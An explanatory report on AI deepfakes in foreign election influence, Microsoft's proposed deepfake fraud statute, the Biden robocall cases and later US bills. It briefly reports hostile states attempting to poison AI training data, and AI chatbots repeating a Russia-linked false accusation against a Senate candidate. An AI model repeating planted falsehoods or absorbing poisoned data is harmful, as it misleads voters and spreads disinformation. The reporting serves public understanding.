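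If the operators used AI to alter the speaker's face or voice, the Walz video was an AI fake with a far larger audience than the Harris deepfake. If they used an actor and ordinary editing, it was another success for the older method. Either answer fits MTAC's broader argument, because its fifth condition covers unfamiliar people such as a former student, and this makes the argument hard to disprove. The video is therefore weak evidence that simple fakes work best, and it shows that analysts could not always tell whether a fake was made with AI.

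### How far the evidence goes

MTAC did not publish its log of AI incidents, so readers cannot check how many fakes it examined, how it classified them or whether the cases in the reports were typical. The log can also only contain what the analysts noticed. It would omit deepfakes that nobody recognised and most material in private messages.

Views are a poor measure of persuasion. A person may watch a video to mock it, and automated accounts can inflate the count. Microsoft later described a broader measure of impact that combines audience size, political stakes, and how long the content keeps circulating. This measure also does not show whether anyone changed their mind or their vote.

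Other organizations reached similar conclusions from different material. In September 2024 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed MTAC's finding that Russian actors had staged the hit-and-run video. It judged that AI was speeding up influence operations but had not yet transformed them. In October OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations and cyber campaigns since the start of the year, and had seen no evidence that its models helped them build viral audiences. In December Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated around the year's major elections. Meta's figure depends on which posts the fact-checkers chose to examine, and both companies had an interest in showing that their products had done little harm.

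In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied cases from a public list collected by the magazine *Wired*. They found no deceptive intent in half of the cases, including those in which campaigns used AI to translate or deliver their own messages. For the deceptive half, they argued that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Their sample included domestic politics and was not random, so it cannot confirm MTAC's findings about foreign states, but it does support the view that an inability to make convincing fakes rarely held deceivers back.

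None of this covers the use of AI to produce more material. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025), a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, compared articles that DC Weekly, one of the sites in Storm-1516's network, published before and after its operators began using generative AI. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects afterwards. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A ranking of individual videos by views would not reveal these results.

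MTAC also reported that Storm-2035 used AI to rewrite stolen news, and it named Volga Flood, a Russian media operation also known as Rybar, as a leader in using AI to expand its output. Clint Watts, who leads MTAC, told Swenson that many foreign actors had returned to simpler methods because AI was "probably more time-consuming and not more effective". His explanation applies much better to elaborate videos than to text.

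### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's assessment soon shifted. In October 2025, the company wrote in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) that states' use of AI in influence operations had increased over the previous six months. Its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025), shows a rapid rise in AI content that analysts attributed to hostile states. Klepper (2025), writing for the Associated Press, reported more than 200 instances in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024 and over ten times the number in 2023. Zhou (2025), writing for California Insider, gave the same total but described the increase since July 2024 as more than fourfold. Both accounts can be true, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

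These counts cover all influence operations, not only those aimed at elections, and may have grown partly because MTAC was looking harder. The 2025 report nonetheless describes a change in strategy as well as scale. It identifies "AI-first actors" that rely mainly on AI and are "shifting from spectacle to saturation", publishing so much synthetic material that audiences stop caring and detection systems cannot keep up. Other new techniques included digital copies of trusted news presenters and attempts to plant misleading material in the data used to train AI models.

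MTAC does not appear to have repeated its series of election reports for the US midterms of November 2026. Microsoft's page for the team carries a notice about AI use in 2025, but its list of reports ends with October 2024. The next Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2026) covers the year to June 2026, so it stops four months before the vote. Outside analysts still depend on such publications. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026), for example, uses threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors to trace how foreign tactics are changing.

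The Trump administration had also scaled back efforts against foreign disinformation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that federal cooperation with states and industry had weakened. A company's attribution is harder to check if the government no longer publishes findings of its own, like those it released on the hit-and-run video.

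In November 2023, MTAC argued that midterms offer foreign states limited gains because local voters and candidates in hundreds of districts are difficult to understand. AI may now reduce that difficulty. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that US adversaries had used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, although it was unclear whether they were doing so against the midterms. Senator Mark Warner told Drozdiak that such tools can help foreign actors identify audiences.

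On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the false claims to their users. Storm-1516 had needed a network of fake news sites to make its stories look independently confirmed, but here the AI tools supplied some of that credibility. The 2024 accord did not cover text, so it would not have applied to the tools' written answers.

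The 2024 thesis now holds only in a narrower form. Nothing published since shows that a technically impressive deepfake persuades more people than a simple, well-timed and widely promoted accusation. But MTAC treated simple fakes and synthetic video as alternatives, at a time when synthetic video was harder to make and often unconvincing. If an operator can generate a plausible witness as easily as it can hire an actor, a simple fake may also be an AI fake.

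## The proposed deepfake fraud statute and the separate election bill

In the foreword to Microsoft's white paper of 30 July 2024, Brad Smith singled out three requests to US lawmakers:

1. **A deepfake fraud statute.** Congress should pass a federal law that lets prosecutors and state attorneys general pursue AI-generated fraud and scams.
2. **Mandatory provenance labels.** Congress should require providers of AI systems to label synthetic content with state-of-the-art provenance tools.
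3. **Updated laws on sexual imagery.** Federal and state laws on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images should cover AI-generated content.

Microsoft made its election requests separately, later in the white paper, where it backed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and urged the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to act on deceptive campaign advertisements. In Microsoft's launch post, Smith wrote that people had "rightfully" focused on election deepfakes but that other crimes needed equal attention. He wanted the fraud statute to stop criminals from stealing from "everyday Americans".

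The labelling duty would apply to companies whose systems can create sophisticated audio and visual content, but Microsoft proposed no penalty for those that failed to label. It named C2PA as an example of a suitable standard but advised lawmakers not to write any particular standard into law. It also wanted a ban on stripping provenance data to deceive, and compared such a ban to the law against removing a car's identification number.

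The request on sexual imagery is also relevant to elections. Shortly before Northern Ireland's legislative elections in 2022, a 40-second sexual deepfake of Cara Hunter, a 24-year-old politician, spread around the world. Hunter narrowly won her seat but believed the video had done lasting damage to her reputation. A ban on deceptive campaign advertisements might not cover such a video, but a law on intimate images would.

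### How the fraud statute would work

Microsoft offered a template, not a finished bill, based on the *Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009*, which the U.S. Congress passed to stop people from faking the number on a phone's display. The act forbids causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information with intent to "defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Microsoft suggested keeping the intent clause and applying it to "the knowing transmission of synthetic content".

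The resulting offence has three elements:

- **Transmission.** Making a deepfake and keeping it would not be an offence. Sending one could be, even if nobody believed it or lost money.
- **Knowledge.** The wording leaves open whether senders must know that the content is synthetic or only that they are sending it. Under the first reading, people who forward a deepfake they believe to be genuine would be safe.
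- **Intent.** The sender must mean to defraud, to cause harm or to obtain something of value wrongfully. Any one of these is enough.

The caller ID law that Microsoft used as a model applies only to "misleading or inaccurate" information, but Microsoft's suggested wording covers all synthetic content. Read literally, it would include a clearly labelled AI cartoon if the sender meant to cause harm. Microsoft probably left out the limit by mistake, since it introduced the wording as a ban on "deceptive content", and Congress could easily add it.

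Microsoft wanted the statute to include both civil and criminal provisions. It suggested criminal penalties, seizure and forfeiture of property, and court orders to stop the conduct, but did not suggest a maximum fine or sentence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, could enforce the law, and the Justice Department could prosecute offenders. State attorneys general could bring their own cases, and the federal government could intervene in them. States could pass further laws against synthetic fraud.

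### The New Hampshire robocall as a test of existing law

The FCC soon applied the caller ID law to an election deepfake. According to the agency's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, wrote a script for a fake message from President Biden in January 2024. He included the word "malarkey", which he considered Biden's signature catchphrase. An acquaintance produced the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs.

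On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, a calling company made 9,581 calls to potential voters. The message told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November. Kramer chose a New Hampshire number for the caller ID because he thought residents would be more likely to answer. The number belonged to the household of a former state party chair who was leading a drive to write Biden's name on the ballot.

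On 8 February the FCC confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's existing limits on robocalls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. But the law firm Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) explains that the fines the agency proposed in May were for the false caller ID, not the AI voice. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the network, of breaking the robocall limits. Lingo settled for $1 million in August. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, finding that he had intended to defraud and cause harm.

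A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges* (Ramer, 2025). Kramer admitted arranging the calls but testified that he wanted to warn the public about AI. His defence argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. It also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not entered the primary. Kramer told Ramer that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

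The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters had meanwhile sued Kramer and three companies. Two of the companies, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, acknowledged in a settlement that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters. Kramer never appeared in court. In October 2025 a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025) recommended judgment against him on all four claims, but proposed a different injunction from the one the plaintiffs wanted. The court then found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political messages. It awarded damages to the three voters and permanently barred him from similar robocalls, the League of Women Voters reported.

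Existing law therefore applied to the robocall, but largely because Kramer used the telephone. If he had posted the same recording on social media, neither the caller ID law nor the robocall limits would have applied. The FCC and the League also won with little opposition, since Kramer gave the agency no substantive answer and ignored the lawsuit. He did contest the criminal charges, and was acquitted at trial.

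This is a good argument for a law aimed at the deepfake itself, but such a law would not have guaranteed a conviction. A jury would still have had to decide what Kramer intended, and he described the call as his "one good deed" of the year.

### Four cases and the words "cause harm"

Microsoft's main example of deepfake fraud came from Hong Kong. In January 2024 an employee at a multinational company's branch there received a message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, who was based in Britain. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues, all made from publicly available video. The employee transferred money to various bank accounts as instructed, and the company lost $25 million.

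The proposed wording clearly covers this conduct because the callers intended to defraud, so the words "cause harm" are not needed here. It is unclear whether an American court could hear the case, because the employee worked in Hong Kong and Microsoft's suggested wording has no provision on conduct abroad.

The New Hampshire robocall is less straightforward. Kramer knowingly sent synthetic content, but he was not trying to take the voters' money, and it would be hard to argue that he "obtained" their votes. A prosecutor would probably rely on "cause harm" and argue that tricking people out of voting harms them. The FCC's finding against Kramer supports this reading because the agency applied the same three kinds of intent, although it also found an intent to defraud.

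Whether the statute covers a foreign deepfake of a candidate, such as the Russian fake of Kamala Harris's voice, depends mostly on the meaning of "harm". If the word includes damage to a candidate's reputation or chances, the statute covers the deepfake, but it could also cover many AI-made attack ads by American campaigns, because such ads are meant to hurt an opponent's chances. If "harm" means only something like financial loss or physical danger, the statute does not cover the deepfake.

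A staged video without AI, such as the Russian hit-and-run video about Harris, falls outside the wording whatever its makers intended.

Microsoft did not define harm, but the history of the caller ID law suggests that the term covers more than financial loss. In its 2011 order on that law, the FCC gave "swatting", in which a caller reports a false emergency so that armed police go to someone's address, as an example of the abuses that had become more common. A phone number on a display expresses very little, whereas synthetic content includes political argument and satire. The same wording would therefore restrict much more speech in the proposed deepfake statute than in the caller ID law.

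### The election bill and the FEC petition

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act avoids this problem by addressing elections directly. Its Senate sponsors in 2024 were Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons and Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. The bill would ban "materially deceptive" AI depictions of candidates, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms' use of AI-generated content, according to Microsoft.

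On paper, the bill would cover a deepfake like the one of Harris. It might also have weakened part of Kramer's defence, because Biden was running for president in 2024 even though he had not entered New Hampshire's primary. But the bill is narrower than the Munich accord, whose definition includes false information about how to vote. The bill would not apply to an AI-generated recording of an election official giving the wrong polling date, because the recording depicts no candidate.

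Microsoft's other federal election request was for prompt guidance on a petition before the FEC. An existing rule forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting other candidates or parties. The petition, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, asked the commission to clarify that this rule applies to deliberately deceptive AI advertisements. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule but issued guidance that the existing one applies whatever technology a campaign uses, which gave Microsoft part of what it wanted. The rule still does not cover ordinary users or foreign governments acting on their own.

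Microsoft also encouraged states to ban deceptive AI advertisements or require labels on them, with exceptions to protect free speech. California's experience shows how difficult such laws are to defend. In September 2024 the state banned the distribution of materially deceptive AI content about candidates around elections if it was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. The law allowed satire only with a prominent label. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Harris campaign advertisement using an AI version of her voice, challenged the law in court.

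In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law, and in August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. That month he also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for their users' posts. In Minnesota, another federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend that state's election deepfake law. She found that Kohls lacked standing to sue and that his fellow plaintiff had waited too long, so she did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

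The federal bill has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than California's ban because it exempts parody outright. It would still single out false speech about candidates, and American courts protect political speech especially strongly. The California rulings come from a trial court and do not bind judges elsewhere, but they suggest that a fraud statute covering harm to a candidate's reputation would face the same challenge, with fewer exceptions to help defend it.

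### From the 2024 wording to the AI Fraud Accountability Act

On 4 March 2026, Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, introduced a bill that closely resembles Microsoft's fraud proposal. Vern Buchanan and Darren Soto introduced a companion bill in the House. Smith said Microsoft would "strongly support" the legislation, according to *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), published by Blunt Rochester's office. Other supporters include AARP, the National Consumers League and the Bank Policy Institute.

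The Senate text, the U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, differs from Microsoft's wording in several ways:

| | Microsoft's 2024 proposal | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly transmitting synthetic content | Falsely posing as a real or imaginary person in a digital impersonation |
| Content | Any synthetic content | Audio or images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from genuine ones |
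| Intent | To defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value | To defraud someone of money, a document or another thing of value |
| Longest prison term | Not specified | Three years |
| Enforcement | FCC or FTC, Justice Department, state attorneys general | Justice Department and FTC |
| Free speech | No exception specified | Clause protecting parody, satire, journalism and other First Amendment rights |
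| Conduct abroad | Not addressed | Explicit jurisdiction over the criminal offence |

The most important change is that the bill omits "cause harm". It would apply to frauds like the one in Hong Kong, but probably not to the Biden robocall, unless a court treated a vote as a "thing of value" that Kramer had tried to take. It would not cover the staged Harris video or a foreign deepfake that only attacked a candidate's reputation. The bill therefore separates fraud from elections much more clearly than Microsoft's wording did.

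The bill is broader in one respect, since it covers impersonations made with any "computer-generated or technological means". Prosecutors therefore would not have to prove that the offender used AI, and a sufficiently realistic fake made with ordinary editing software would also count.

The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in the U.S. Congress in November 2025, takes a different approach by adding penalties for the use of AI to existing laws on mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. For ordinary wire fraud with AI, it sets a maximum fine of $1 million but keeps the existing maximum prison term of 20 years, so its real effect is on fines. NBC News' *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025) gave the maximum prison term for wire fraud as 30 years, but the bill sets that maximum for bank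 fraud.

Lieu and Dunn's bill also adds the use of AI to the existing ban on impersonating federal officials. They cited fake calls in the voices of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The bill's exception for satire applies only if the maker clearly discloses that the content is not authentic. The AI Fraud Accountability Act has no such condition.

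### Objections to a deepfake fraud law

A sceptic could reply that deepfake scams are already illegal. Wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic communications, whatever tools the offender uses, and its maximum sentence is far longer than the three years in the 2026 bill. Microsoft acknowledged that Congress could revise existing fraud laws instead. In *Legislation Modernizes Federal Law to Protect Americans from Digital Fraud*, from Congressman Vern Buchanan's office, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said those laws "were not designed" for voice and face cloning within minutes. Such fast cloning is a reason to expect more fraud, but the group did not identify a fraud that prosecutors cannot charge under existing law.

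The better argument for the bill is civil enforcement. In March 2024 the FTC issued a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, but it does not cover a scammer who imitates someone's grandchild. The bill would let the FTC pursue that scammer without a criminal trial. It is therefore odd that the bill gives no role to state attorneys general, whom Smith mentioned when he asked for the statute.

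The free speech objection is stronger against Microsoft's wording than against the 2026 bill. The bill removes "cause harm", which eliminates most of the risk that prosecutors would use a fraud law against political satire, and its protective clause reduces that risk further. Without "cause harm", however, the law would not help with most election deepfakes, which makes the separate election bill more important.

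Critics could also point out that Microsoft, which makes AI tools, proposed a law that punishes the people who misuse them. In the robocall case, the fraud statute would have applied to Kramer but probably not to ElevenLabs. Microsoft's separate labelling request would put a duty on toolmakers, including Microsoft, but would not make them liable for the fraud. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, goes further by also covering people who provide "substantial assistance" to others. The robocall case gives some support to that approach, because Lingo agreed to pay $1 million for its part in the calls, while Kramer refused to pay anything.

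Many culprits are abroad, where American investigators may not be able to arrest them. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* reported this objection to the 2025 bill, along with doubts about how prosecutors would prove that an offender used AI. Extending a law to people abroad is easier than arresting them, and the FCC did so in 2019 when it applied its caller ID rules to people outside the country who call American recipients (Federal Register, 2019). The AI Fraud Accountability Act would also have the FTC list the ten countries where most offences originate and allow it to seek cooperation agreements with them. Such agreements might help against criminal gangs in countries willing to cooperate, but they would do little against an operation run by a foreign government. Seizing websites or accounts within American reach may work better, and Microsoft's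 2024 proposal included seizure powers.

### Where the requests stood in 2026

Congress has acted most clearly on sexual imagery. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them. As of 3 August 2026, the Take It Down Act was the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's selection of federal AI bills.

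The labelling request had not led to a comparable federal law. One bill in the tracker would require labels only on AI content that federal officials publish, and it had not advanced beyond introduction.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act expired with the previous Congress in January 2025. Klobuchar reintroduced it, but in August 2026 Steptoe still listed it as "Introduced", along with three newer election bills. One of those three would require disclosure of AI content in certain political communications, and the other two would ban false or fraudulent AI content about elections or candidates.

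Both fraud bills were also still at the first stage. The House version of the *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026) had gone to four committees, any of which could slow it down. In May the House Financial Services Committee approved several other measures on financial fraud, including one that would require federal agencies to draw up a strategy against AI-powered fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026). The AI Fraud Accountability Act does not appear to have advanced since August, and it will expire unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.
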